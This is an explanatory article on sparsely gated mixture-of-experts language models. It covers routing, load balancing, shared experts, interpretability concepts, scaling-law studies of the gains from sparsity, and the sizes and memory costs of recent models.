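# Sparsely gated mixture-of-experts networks: what they gain in scale and what they cost in interpretability

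## What a sparsely gated mixture-of-experts layer computes

A mixture-of-experts network is a neural network that contains many smaller networks, called experts, and a small function, called the router, that determines which experts run on a given input. In the sparsely gated form, only a few experts run each time, so the network can store far more parameters (the numbers that training sets) than it uses on any one input. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, call the design ubiquitous in large language models.

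Engineers adopted the mixture-of-experts layer to scale up networks. A network split into separate parts also seems like it should be easier to understand, because we might be able to learn what each part is for. How much the split helps depends on what the parts compute.

### The dense layer

Most language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of *d* numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, each with two parts. Self-attention moves information between positions, so that the vector for "bank" can take in something from "river" a few words earlier. A feed-forward layer then works on each position separately. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMoE*, write the block as

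$$u_t = \text{Attention}(h)_t + h_t, \qquad h'_t = \text{FFN}(u_t) + u_t$$

where *t* is the position in the text. The vector that represents a token at any point along the way is its hidden state. In both steps the old vector stays and the new result comes on top of it. This running sum is the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it.

The feed-forward layer multiplies the hidden state by a matrix to get *m* intermediate numbers, called neurons, sets the negative ones to zero (or applies a similar function), and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get back to *d* numbers. The two matrices hold 2*dm* parameters. In a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token, doubling *m* doubles both how much the layer can store and how much computation it does per token.

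### Experts, router and top-k routing

A mixture-of-experts layer breaks that link. In place of one feed-forward network it has *N* of them, usually identical in shape but each with its own weights. The router is usually a single matrix with one row per expert. Multiplying a row by the hidden state *x* gives that expert's score. The layer keeps the *k* experts with the highest scores, runs only those, and adds up their outputs:

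$$y = \sum_{i \in T} g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

Here *T* is the set of chosen experts, $E_i(x)$ is the output vector of expert *i*, and $g_i(x)$ is its weight. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) introduced this form of top-k routing. The softmax function turns the scores into weights. It raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the weights are positive and sum to 1.

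Suppose a layer has four experts and *k* = 2, and the router scores for a token are 2, 1, 0 and −1. Experts 1 and 2 have the highest scores. Since *e*² is 7.389 and *e*¹ is 2.718, their weights are 7.389/10.107 = 0.731 and 2.718/10.107 = 0.269. The layer's output is 0.731 times the output of expert 1 plus 0.269 times the output of expert 2. Experts 3 and 4 do not run. The next token has a different hidden state, so it may go to a different pair of experts. The next layer has its own router and experts.

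Some designs, including *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021), take the softmax over all *N* scores before dropping all but the top *k*. In the worked case, the weights would then be 0.644 and 0.237, which no longer sum to 1. The order matters a good deal when *k* = 1, because a softmax over a single score is always 1, so training could not adjust the router through that weight. Shazeer and colleagues had conjectured for this sort of reason that routing needed at least two experts per token. Fedus and colleagues kept the weight from the full softmax and trained models successfully with one.

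The hard cut-off can make the layer's output jump. If the hidden state drifts until expert 3 overtakes expert 2, expert 3's contribution abruptly replaces expert 2's in the sum. Shazeer and colleagues called these jumps "theoretically scary" but had not found them to be a problem in practice.

A layer's total parameters are all the weights it stores, and its active parameters are those it uses on one token. In one of their language models, Shazeer and colleagues used hidden states of 512 numbers and experts with 1,024 neurons, so each expert had 2 × 512 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 parameters. The router adds 512 parameters for each expert.

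| Layer | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, 2,048 neurons | 2,097,152 | 2,097,152 |
| 4 experts, k = 2 | 4,196,352 | 2,099,200 |
| 256 experts, k = 2 | 268,566,528 | 2,228,224 |

Going from 4 experts to 256 multiplies the stored parameters by 64 and raises the active ones by about 6 per cent, all of it in the router. The ratio *k*/*N* is the routing sparsity, with smaller ratios being sparser. The active share of a whole model is larger than *k*/*N*, because every token uses all of the attention parameters. Sparse routing saves arithmetic but not memory, since the machine must hold all the experts in case any of them is needed for the next token. In training experiments, the extra stored parameters improve prediction at equal computation.

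### Why routers collapse

Without a correction, the router tends to keep choosing the same few experts. Shazeer and colleagues observed that this imbalance reinforces itself because the favoured experts get more training, become better, and are then chosen for still more tokens. They trained otherwise identical models with 256 experts, with and without a correction. The correction reduced the busiest expert's load from 17.8 times the average to 1.14 times, and lowered the model's perplexity, a measure of error in predicting text, from 39.8 to 35.6.

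Why don't the neglected experts recover, if using them would help? Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026), in *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, give a mathematical answer. They treat training as a smooth flow in which the router's scores move so as to reduce the error. A tiny probability slows this down twice over. An expert with almost no weight hardly affects the output, so the error has hardly any bearing on its score. And when the score does move, the probability hardly follows, because softmax is nearly flat there. With two experts, where *p* is the probability of the neglected one and *A* is the advantage of shifting weight to it, their equations reduce to

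$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2A\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

If *A* stays roughly steady, the recovery time grows in proportion to 1/*p*. An expert whose probability has fallen to 0.1 per cent needs about ten times as long to recover as one at 1 per cent. This analysis assumes that every expert runs on every input, with its output weighted by its softmax probability. Recovery is harder under top-k routing, because a token doesn't update the weights of experts outside its chosen set.

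*Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons to prevent collapse. Unused experts waste parameters, and because large models spread their experts over many processors, the layer cannot finish until the busiest processor does. Some systems cap the number of tokens each expert may take from a batch. In the design of Fedus and colleagues, a token sent to a full expert skips the layer, and its hidden state passes unchanged along the residual stream.

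### Load balancing

The usual remedy is a load-balancing loss, a penalty that training tries to keep small along with the prediction error. In the version of Fedus and colleagues, for *k* = 1, it is

$$L_{\text{balance}} = \alpha\,N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\,P_i$$

where $f_i$ is the fraction of tokens in the batch that go to expert *i*, $P_i$ is the router's average probability for expert *i* over the same tokens, and *α* sets the strength of the penalty. They used *α* = 0.01. With four experts and perfectly even routing, every $f_i$ and $P_i$ is 1/4 and the sum times *N* comes to 1. If instead every token goes to expert 1, with average probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, it comes to 2.8. The formula multiplies two similar-looking quantities for a practical reason. $f_i$ is a count, which jumps, so training can't follow its slope. $P_i$ is smooth, and the slope of the penalty with respect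 to $P_i$ is $\alpha N f_i$. Training therefore lowers the probabilities of the most crowded experts hardest. For larger *k*, Dai and colleagues divide the count by *k* so that the scale stays the same.

The penalty does not distinguish between an uneven load that is a fault and one that arises because experts have specialized, which matters for interpretability. Its effect depends heavily on which tokens are counted. Qiu and colleagues point out that common training software computed $f_i$ separately for each micro-batch, the handful of texts that one processor handles at a time. If those texts are all computer code, the penalty pushes the router to spread code evenly over all the experts. When they instead pooled the counts over the full batch, the average perplexity of a model with 3.4 billion total parameters fell from 8.17 to 8.04, and experts with a marked preference for code or mathematics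 appeared where there had been almost none.

When they drew a random sample from the full batch that was only as large as a micro-batch, they got nearly the same benefit (8.04), so the benefit came from the variety of the texts rather than from a larger, less noisy count. Wang and colleagues offer a possible explanation. They prove, in a simplified model, that balancing makes the router insensitive to whatever direction the hidden states in a batch have in common. In a batch of only code, that direction presumably includes the fact that the text is code. So when a trained model's experts show no preference for subject matter, the cause may be how its developers computed the balancing penalty, rather than anything about mixtures of experts as such.

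*Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) balances the load without a penalty. It gives each expert a bias that goes up when the expert is underused and down when it is overloaded. The bias affects which experts are chosen but not their weights in the sum. In the worked case, a bias of 1.5 for expert 3 would raise its score from 0 to 1.5, past expert 2. Experts 1 and 3 would then run, with weights of 0.881 and 0.119 computed from their original scores of 2 and 0. A record of which experts ran therefore partly reflects the balancing scheme.

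The Chinese company DeepSeek used this method for its DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V4 models, according to *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2025). *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's developers found the bias insufficient by itself and combined it with a weak load-balancing loss. Like the penalty, the bias method worked much better when Qiu and colleagues used counts from the full batch rather than from each micro-batch.

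### Shared experts

Balancing creates a further difficulty. Every token needs some of the same processing, basic grammar for instance, and if tokens spread evenly over the experts then each expert has to learn it separately. Dai and colleagues dealt with this by setting aside one or more shared experts that run on every token, whatever the router's scores. The output becomes

$$y = \sum_{\text{shared}} E_j(x) + \sum_{i \in T} g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

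The shared experts are meant to collect common knowledge, leaving the routed experts free to specialise by handling inputs or performing operations that other experts do not. Dai and colleagues credit an earlier prototype of this design to engineers who had adopted it for efficiency.

One test used a trained model with one shared expert and 63 routed experts, seven of which run on each token. When the shared expert was switched off and an eighth routed expert ran in its place, the prediction error on the Pile, a large collection of text, rose from 1.808 to 2.414. A dense model with about a tenth of the total parameters scored 2.060. So the shared expert did something the routed experts could not replace, though the test does not show what. Some damage was to be expected, since the model had trained with this expert always on. The number of shared experts mattered little, as models of the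 same total size trained with one, two or four had errors within 0.005 of each other.

### From modules to scale

The idea is much older than the language models that use it, and it began with a different purpose. When one network learns several subtasks, the weight changes that help with one interfere with the others. In 1991, *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, by Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, addressed this problem with a "modular version" of an ordinary multilayer network. A gating network would allocate cases among separate experts, so that learning one subtask would not disturb the weights used for another.

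Their main technical point concerned how to measure error. Suppose *d* is the desired output, $o_i$ the output of expert *i*, and $p_i$ its share. One could compare the target with the blended output:

$$E = \Big\|\,d - \sum_i p_i\,o_i\Big\|^2$$

But then each expert learns to make up whatever the others have left over, and many experts end up working on every case. Jacobs and colleagues instead held each expert responsible for the whole answer:

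$$E = \sum_i p_i\,\|d - o_i\|^2$$

Under this measure, the experts compete, and the system tends to give each case to a single expert. The researchers tested a refined version of the measure on recordings of four vowels from 75 speakers, using simple experts that could each draw only one straight line through the data. The mixtures reached the same accuracy as standard networks in about half as many passes through the data. In the run they describe in detail, a plot clearly shows that one expert handled one pair of similar vowels and two others divided the remaining pair.

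In all their runs, all but two or three of the experts ended up doing almost none of the work. In 1991 this was economical, because the system used only as many experts as the problem needed. It became a defect once the aim was to store as much as possible.

In 2017, Shazeer and colleagues built layers with up to 131,072 experts and 137 billion parameters. *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (Fedus, Dean and Zoph, 2022) describes how, after some years of little activity, engineers put such layers into transformers in place of the feed-forward layers. The modern layer adds up its experts' outputs and trains on the result. Jacobs and colleagues had given up this blended form because it made experts depend on one another. A modern expert supplies a correction to a residual stream, to which other experts and layers also contribute, so it never has to produce a complete answer,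 and nothing in its training requires the correction to make sense by itself.

### What researchers mean by features

Interpretability research studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Much of it starts from the working hypothesis that a network represents a concept as a direction in the space of hidden states. If there is a direction for "this text is French", a hidden state that extends further along it represents that concept more strongly. Such a direction is a concept feature. An input feature, by contrast, is one measured variable of the input, such as longitude in a table of house prices.

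Superposition means storing more concept features than the hidden state has dimensions. A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, but it can fit three at 120 degrees to each other. If one of the three concepts is present with strength 1, measuring along its direction gives 1, and measuring along each of the others gives −0.5. Setting negative values to zero removes this error. If two concepts are present together, each measures only 0.5, and if all three are, they cancel out. The arrangement therefore works well only when the concepts rarely occur together. A space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions has room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions, so a network can store a great many rare concepts with only a little interference.

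A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one concept and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones, such as legal citations and the names of flowers. Superposition is one cause of polysemanticity. When there are more directions than neurons, the directions can't each have their own neuron, and a single neuron takes part in many of them. The neuron's role is then hard to describe, even with a complete list of the texts that activate it. The same terms apply to a whole expert, which is polysemantic if it runs on several unrelated groups of tokens, regardless of whether its individual neurons are.

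A sparse autoencoder is a tool for recovering concept features from superposition. It is a separate network that researchers train on the hidden states of a finished model. From a hidden state *x* of perhaps 512 numbers it computes a much longer list *a*, perhaps 16,000 numbers, and from that list it tries to rebuild *x* as a sum of fixed directions, one for each entry. Its training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |a_j|$$

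where $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. The second term keeps most entries at zero, so that each hidden state comes out as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers then look at the texts on which an entry is active and try to put a name to it. The names are interpretations, the reconstruction is never perfect, and a dictionary of another size may divide the concepts up differently.

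### Three questions about a prediction

Someone who calls a mixture-of-experts model interpretable may have any of three questions in mind, and answering one does not answer the others.

Attribution divides a model's output into shares among the input features to show which ones mattered. If a model turns down a loan application, for example, the applicant wants to know whether the reason was income, age or address. The features are the columns in a table of data, and usually the tokens of the prompt in a language model.

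The layer's output is a sum with one term per expert, so each expert's contribution to that output can be measured exactly. The contribution is the expert's output multiplied by the router's weight, so the weight alone isn't enough to measure it. If expert 1 in the worked case produced a vector of length 0.1 and expert 2 one of length 3, their contributions would have lengths of 0.073 and 0.807, and expert 2 would have contributed eleven times as much despite its smaller weight. The split is exact only for the output of that layer, since later layers transform the sum in ways that mix the terms. An expert's term also can't be divided further into shares for the input features, because the expert processes the whole input vector at once.

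Researchers build sparse autoencoders to find out which concepts a model used. For example, the model may have recognised that the text was a contract and that the clause was about termination. A list of active experts provides this information only if each expert stands for a concept that a person can name, which has to be tested empirically.

Wang and colleagues argue that because the router is a linear function, tokens with similar hidden states must get similar scores, though quite different hidden states can also end up with the same experts. Explaining why a given expert ran requires knowing what the hidden state represents. They therefore conclude that understanding specialisation is at least as hard as understanding hidden states, which is an unsolved problem in dense models too.

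## Training experiments that measure the gain from sparsity

Researchers measure the gain from sparse routing by training many models of different designs and comparing their loss, the average error in predicting the next token. Loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity, so lowering it by 0.01 lowers perplexity by about 1 per cent. For a fair comparison the models usually get equal training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications. To a good approximation this is

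$$C \approx 6\,N_{\text{act}}\,D$$

where $N_{\text{act}}$ is the number of active parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. Idle experts do not appear in the formula. Training a model with 1 billion active parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, whether the model stores 1 billion parameters or 50 billion.

The size of the gain depends on what else the researchers hold fixed. If they fix the number of active parameters, adding experts takes almost no extra compute and nearly always helps. If they fix the total number of parameters because memory is limited, a sparser model uses fewer parameters on each token, which can help or hurt.

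### The first scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to many small training runs and use to predict the loss of larger ones. Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, fitted the first one for models with routing. They trained 168 models in six base sizes, with up to 512 experts per layer. Leaving out a correction for very small and very large numbers of experts, their law is

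$$\log L = a\log N + b\log E + c\,\log N\,\log E + d$$

where *L* is the loss, *N* the size of the dense model they started from and *E* the number of experts. More experts lowered the loss at every size they trained. But the term with *c* works against the gain as *N* grows, so the law implied that routing would stop paying off in large enough models.

Clark and colleagues reached that conclusion because they trained every model on the same 130 billion tokens, whatever its size. This was too little data for the larger models, and mixtures need more data than dense models to do well. In *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) varied both the amount of data and the size of the experts, and found that the advantage grew with scale. Their scaling law predicted that a mixture trained with 10²⁰ FLOPs would match a dense model trained with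 20 times as many, and that the factor would pass 40 at 10²⁵ FLOPs.

Those factors now look too high. In *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), Tian, Chen and colleagues usually measured factors below 10 at the scales they tested. They attribute the difference partly to Krajewski and colleagues' sparser design and partly to that team's use of the same training settings for every model. The 1,800 training runs in *Hyperparameter Scaling Laws Across MoE Sparsity* (2026) support the second explanation. The best learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) and the best batch size differ between a dense model and a mixture that activates 1/64 of its parameters, even when active parameters and data are the same. Settings that suit only one of the two can therefore distort the comparison.

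### Efficiency leverage

Tian and colleagues, at the Chinese company Ant Group, express the gain as a single number. The efficiency leverage of a mixture design is the compute a dense model needs to reach some loss, divided by the compute the mixture needs to reach the same loss:

$$EL = \frac{C_{\text{dense}}}{C_{\text{MoE}}}$$

Suppose a dense model reaches a certain loss after 7 × 10²¹ FLOPs. A mixture with a leverage of 7 reaches the same loss after 10²¹ FLOPs, 86 per cent fewer. If the dense run takes 70 days, the mixture takes 10, provided the machines perform operations at the same rate in both runs.

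The researchers trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. Before comparing designs, they searched for good learning rates and batch sizes at each compute budget, and for how best to divide each budget between model size and data. Mixtures did best with fewer active parameters and more training tokens than dense models. The baseline layer had 64 routed experts, two of which run for each token, plus one shared expert. The researchers changed one property of this design at a time. They trained each model on over three times its compute-optimal number of tokens, because developers often do this.

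The most important property was the activation ratio, the share of a layer's experts that run on a token. It is the routing sparsity *k*/*N* with any shared experts counted in both *k* and *N*. Tian and colleagues kept the number and size of the active experts fixed and raised the total from 2 to 256, which lowered the ratio from 100 to 0.8 per cent. At every compute budget, up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, the sparsest model had the lowest loss. The leverage at a given ratio also grew with the budget.

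Their fitted law combines the activation ratio *A*, the compute *C* and the granularity *G*, a measure of how small the experts are:

$$EL = \hat{A}^{\,\alpha + \beta\log G + \gamma(\log G)^2}, \qquad \alpha = a + d\log C$$

With their fitted values, $\hat{A}$ is very nearly *A* + 0.016. The leverage is above 1 for any sparse layer because $\hat{A}$ is below 1 and the exponent is negative. Each tenfold increase in compute makes the exponent more negative by 0.076. The table gives the leverage for *G* = 12, using base-10 logarithms of *C* and base-2 logarithms of *G* because these bases reproduce their published prediction.

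| Activation ratio | Leverage at 10²⁰ FLOPs | Leverage at 10²² FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| 12.5% | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| 3.1% | 4.6 | 7.2 |
| 0.8% | 6.3 | 11.2 |

The right-hand column extends the law to budgets about 30 times larger than any in the sweep. Because of the added 0.016, lowering the ratio hardly changes $\hat{A}$ once the ratio is well below 1.6 per cent, and at 10²² FLOPs the formula never gives more than about 14.

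Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a large Chinese model, also found a gain from sparsity. The developers kept eight routed experts and one shared expert active and varied only the total number. With 384 routed experts, 48 times the number active, reaching a loss of 1.5 took 41 per cent less compute than with 64, 28 per cent less than with 128 and 13 per cent less than with 256 (factors of 1.69, 1.39 and 1.15). A model with 512 did better still, but the developers chose 384 because greater sparsity made the infrastructure more complex. The comparison included no dense model, so the figures measure only the gain from making a sparse model sparser.

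*Slicing and Dicing* directly tests whether the gain comes from storing more parameters or from cutting a layer into parts. The researchers cut an ordinary feed-forward layer into two, four or eight smaller networks and ran all of them on every token, so the total and active parameters stayed the same. Loss got worse as the number of parts rose. In their main sweep of real mixtures, by contrast, loss kept falling as the stored expert parameters grew to 128 times the active ones. The smallest mixtures, with 10 or 20 million active parameters, did worse than dense models, but the researchers traced this to short training. When they trained the 10-million models on 20 times as much data and the 20-million models on 5 times as much, the results were much like those at 50 million, where mixtures usually did better than dense models.

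### A test on a larger model

To check their law, Tian and colleagues trained two models on the same trillion tokens: a mixture called Ling-mini-beta, with 0.85 billion active parameters out of 17.5 billion, and a dense model with 6.1 billion. By the formula above, the mixture took about 5.1 × 10²¹ FLOPs to train and the dense model about 3.7 × 10²², just over 7 times as many. The law had predicted a leverage of more than 7 for this kind of design, so the two models should have performed about equally well.

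The dense model learned faster at first, but the two models' final losses were within about 0.01 of each other. Averaged over a wide range of benchmarks, the mixture scored 45.5 and the dense model 44.0. The gap between them varied much more on individual benchmarks. The mixture led 29.8 to 23.7 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 51.8 to 35.4 on HumanEval-Plus, a programming test. It trailed 35.7 to 48.0 on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

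This is good evidence for the law, since Tian and colleagues had fitted it only to leverages below 6 and on much smaller budgets, but it comes from a single pair of models. The law counts two models as equal when their losses match, so it could not have predicted a 12-point deficit on BBH.

### How small the experts should be

Granularity is how finely a layer's parameters are divided into experts. Krajewski and colleagues define it as the number of neurons in the dense layer divided by the number in one expert. At a granularity of 4, each expert is a quarter the size of the dense layer, and four times as many experts run on each token, so the number of active parameters stays the same.

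*The power of fine-grained experts* (2025) uses a simple example to suggest why smaller experts might help. A model that has to handle three topics in three languages needs nine experts if only one runs at a time, one for each combination. If two smaller experts run together, the model needs only six, three for the topics and three for the languages. Trained experts may not divide their work this neatly, but the example shows how combining small experts lets a model reuse parameters. Some interpretability researchers also favour very large numbers of experts, because they find the individual experts easier to describe.

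Tian and colleagues raised the granularity from 2 to 16 by increasing the number of experts from 64 to 512 and shrinking each one to match. Loss fell and then rose again, and was lowest at a granularity of around 12 for every compute budget. At an activation ratio of 3.1 per cent and 10²² FLOPs, their law gives a leverage of 5.3 at a granularity of 2 and 7.2 at a granularity of 12. Granularities between 8 and 16 are almost as good. When the router balanced load poorly, larger experts did better.

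Krajewski and colleagues had reported that finer experts always lowered the loss, but they never trained experts as fine as those for which Tian and colleagues saw the loss rise. The two groups measure granularity on different scales. Tian and colleagues define it as twice the length of the hidden state divided by the number of neurons in an expert, and on that scale the finest experts that Krajewski and colleagues trained have a granularity of 8.

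*Slicing and Dicing* recommends considerably larger experts, about a quarter the size of the dense layer. It suggests that Tian and colleagues may have recommended smaller ones because they tied the size of experts to their number. Model size may also explain part of the difference. In its experiments, the best expert size was between a quarter and a half of the dense layer for models with 50 million active parameters, but an eighth or less for models with 300 million. Larger models might well favour experts as small as those Tian and colleagues recommend.

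Results also conflict on whether shared experts help. Tian and colleagues got their best results with one shared expert, *Slicing and Dicing* reports that adding one left results the same or made them worse, and *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) reports a significant benefit. Both Tian and colleagues and *Slicing and Dicing* report that the choice matters little compared with the number and size of the routed experts.

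### When memory is limited

So far the number of stored parameters has been free to grow. In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) compared this case with one where the number is fixed. They held the compute budget constant and varied the total parameters and the share of inactive experts. When the total could grow, sparser models always had lower loss. The best sparse models stored more parameters than the best dense ones but activated fewer, so the same compute could train them on more tokens.

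In experiments that fixed the total number of parameters, loss followed a U-shaped curve as sparsity increased, and was lowest at an intermediate level. A small model that is too sparse applies very little computation to each token, while a large model that is too dense uses up the compute budget before it has trained on enough data. The optimal sparsity therefore rises with the total number of parameters and falls as the compute budget grows.

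*Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues, 2025) showed that a mixture can outperform a dense model even when memory limits the total number of parameters. The paper compared three models trained with equal compute, each with 1.1 billion total parameters. One was dense, and the other two had two and four experts per layer, with a single expert running on each token. Both mixtures reached a lower loss than the dense model, even though they activated fewer parameters. The four-expert model used 61 per cent fewer FLOPs per token than the dense one, so it could train on about 2.6 times as many tokens with the same compute, and the extra data more than made up for having fewer active parameters.

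This works only while extra data helps more than extra computation per token. Ludziejewski and colleagues used over 280 training runs to estimate the best number of experts for three common amounts of memory. They included the memory a model needs to keep track of 16,000 tokens of text.

| Training compute (FLOPs) | 24 GB | 80 GB | 640 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 16 | 32 or more | 32 or more |
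| 10²² | 4 | 16 | 32 or more |
| 10²³ | 1 (dense) | 8 | 32 or more |
| 10²⁴ | 1 (dense) | 1 (dense) | 16 |

The 24 GB column corresponds to the memory of a good consumer graphics card. A model that has to fit on one should be a mixture of experts if its training budget is modest and dense if the budget is very large. At 10²³ FLOPs, a model this small already has plenty of training data but too few parameters active on each token. The lower rows go far beyond the models trained in the experiments, which had at most 5 billion total parameters, so the trend is more reliable than the exact entries.

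### Recall and reasoning

Two models with the same loss may still differ in what they can do. Abnar and colleagues compared models at equal pretraining loss and found that sparsity made no difference on tasks testing language understanding, common sense and world knowledge, but that sparser models did worse on reading comprehension. They suggest that reading comprehension depends more on computation per token, which sparser models have less of, but they did not confirm this.

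Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, studied the difference more closely. They trained models with 8 to 256 experts per layer, of which 2 to 16 ran on each token, and used the same 125 billion tokens for every model. They measured recall with TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most likely ending for a short description. They measured reasoning with GSM8K and GSM-Plus, two sets of school-level maths word problems.

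Adding experts lowered the pretraining loss throughout, and recall scores improved too. Performance on maths problems improved up to a point and then got worse, even though the pretraining loss was still falling. That point depended on the number of active parameters. Nakamura and colleagues found that, among models with equal active size, sparser ones did better at maths when that size was small and worse when it was large. They also trained a separate set of models mostly on Python code and found the same reversal on programming tests.

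The amount of training data partly explains this. Maths scores peaked at about 20 training tokens per total parameter, which for 125 billion tokens means a model with about 6 billion total parameters. Beyond this size, extra experts still improved recall but harmed reasoning. Each additional expert leaves fewer tokens for the others to learn from. Even at the same number of tokens per parameter, though, models that ran more experts on each token reasoned better.

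Nakamura and colleagues found that more computation per problem and further training both raised scores, but the models with too many experts still fell behind. In one experiment, they had each model answer every problem 128 times and took the most common answer. In another, they trained the models further on maths problems with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers.

Nakamura and colleagues expect that with more training data, the best design for reasoning would be sparser. Ling-mini-beta offers some support. It trained on about 57 tokens per stored parameter, well above 20, and it beat its dense counterpart on MATH and trailed only slightly on GSM8K (58.0 to 59.2), though its poor result on BBH fits less well. The limit on reasoning is probably real for models short of data, but these experiments do not establish where it lies for models trained on many trillions of tokens.

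### From operations to machine time

All these comparisons count operations, and developers pay for machines and time. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, looked at how far the two diverge. They first fitted a new scaling law to mixtures with up to 79 billion total parameters:

$$L = e + a\,N_{\text{tot}}^{-\alpha} + b\,D^{-\beta} + c\,s^{-\lambda} + j\,s^{-\delta}\,N_{\text{tot}}^{-\gamma}\,G^{-\eta}$$

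Here $N_{\text{tot}}$ is the total number of parameters, *s* is the share of them active on each token, and *G* is the granularity as Krajewski and colleagues define it. The terms with *a* and *b* shrink as the model and the data grow. The terms with *c* and *j* are penalties for sparsity, and the *j* term is smaller for large models and fine-grained experts. At equal FLOPs, however, a sparser model can have more total parameters or more data, and this outweighed the penalties throughout the tested range. The sparsest design, with about 98 per cent of its parameters inactive, always performed best.

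They then estimated how long such models take to train on 512 of Nvidia's B200 processors. Different processors hold different experts, so tokens must travel between them, and small experts give each processor many small calculations that leave it partly idle. The sparsest design took 1.70 times as long per FLOP as the least sparse one. For the design with the finest experts, the factor was 2.66. If a slowdown of 1.70 also separated Ling-mini-beta from its dense counterpart, a leverage of 7 in operations would shrink to about 4 in machine time.

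With 32 processors and five days, the best design under the law alone leaves 98.5 per cent of the parameters inactive, but the machines could not carry out the required operations in that time. When Sarkar and colleagues included the real speed of the hardware, a less sparse model was better, with a predicted loss 0.031 lower than that of the sparsest. They tested the approach on real training runs with up to 250 billion total parameters. Ranking the models by hardware use instead of by FLOPs reversed their order, as predicted. The exact optimum depends on the machines, so a lab with faster connections between its processors could use a sparser model.

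*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes recent model families in which total parameters grew much faster than active ones.

Loss curves are even less useful for estimating the cost of running a finished model. At two bytes per parameter, Ling-mini-beta needs 35 GB of memory for its weights, while the equally good dense model needs about 12 GB but does seven times as much arithmetic. Which is cheaper to run depends on the price of memory, how many people use the model at once and how quickly they expect an answer, and a plot of loss against FLOPs shows none of these.

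## Sizes and running costs of models in use

Developers have used much of the gain from sparsity to build larger models. Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral AI released in 2023, has 47 billion parameters. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 60 times as many parameters as Mixtral but uses only 8 times as many on each token.

| Model | Year | Total parameters | Active parameters | Routed experts per layer | Chosen per token |
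|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2023 | 47 billion | 13 billion | 8 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 256 | 8 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 384 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 384 | 6 |
| A.X K2 | 2026 | 688 billion | 33 billion | 256 | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 896 | 16 |

All of these models except Mixtral also have shared experts, usually one per layer, though Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* model card lists two. The parameter counts for DeepSeek-V4-Pro come from the company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and the expert counts from *DeepSeek V4*, an independent guide to the model's configuration files. A.X K2 is part of a South Korean government project to develop national models. Its dimensions, listed in the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), are almost the same as DeepSeek-V3's,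 and both models have 2,048 neurons in each expert.

Newer models are not always larger. In September, DeepSeek (2026) announced V4.1-Flash, which has 552 billion parameters and activates 8 billion of them for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes. The company reported that V4.1-Flash scored higher than V4-Pro on benchmarks, and it began sending V4-Pro's traffic to the smaller model. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, from October, has the same 2.8 trillion parameters as Kimi K3. It is K3 with more training after pretraining, according to the company's Kimi website. The model family in *K2-Horizon* (2026), from November, includes mixtures with 36 and 375 billion parameters, but its four smallest models, from 0.9 to 32 billion, are dense. The smallest is for phones, where memory is scarce.

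The table leaves out the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google because these companies disclose little about their architecture. *LatentMoE* (Elango, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the chipmaker Nvidia, states that many of the best proprietary models are mixtures of experts too. It also gives a detailed account of what such models cost to run.

### Holding the experts in memory

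Routed experts hold 97 per cent of Kimi K3's parameters. Each is a gated feed-forward network, a common variant with three weight matrices instead of two. The model card gives the size of each matrix as 3,584 by 3,072, so an expert has about 33 million parameters. With 896 experts in each of 92 layers (one further layer is dense), the model has 82,432 routed experts with 2.72 trillion parameters in total. Across the 92 layers, the 16 routed experts that run in each layer have a total of 49 billion parameters, a little under half of the active parameters. The rest are mostly in attention and the shared experts.

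The weights of Moonshot's model would take 5.6 TB at 16 bits per parameter. Moonshot stores most of them at about 4 bits, and adapted the model to the lower precision during the later stages of training. The files on Hugging Face total 1.56 TB. DeepSeek also stores V4's routed experts at 4 bits.

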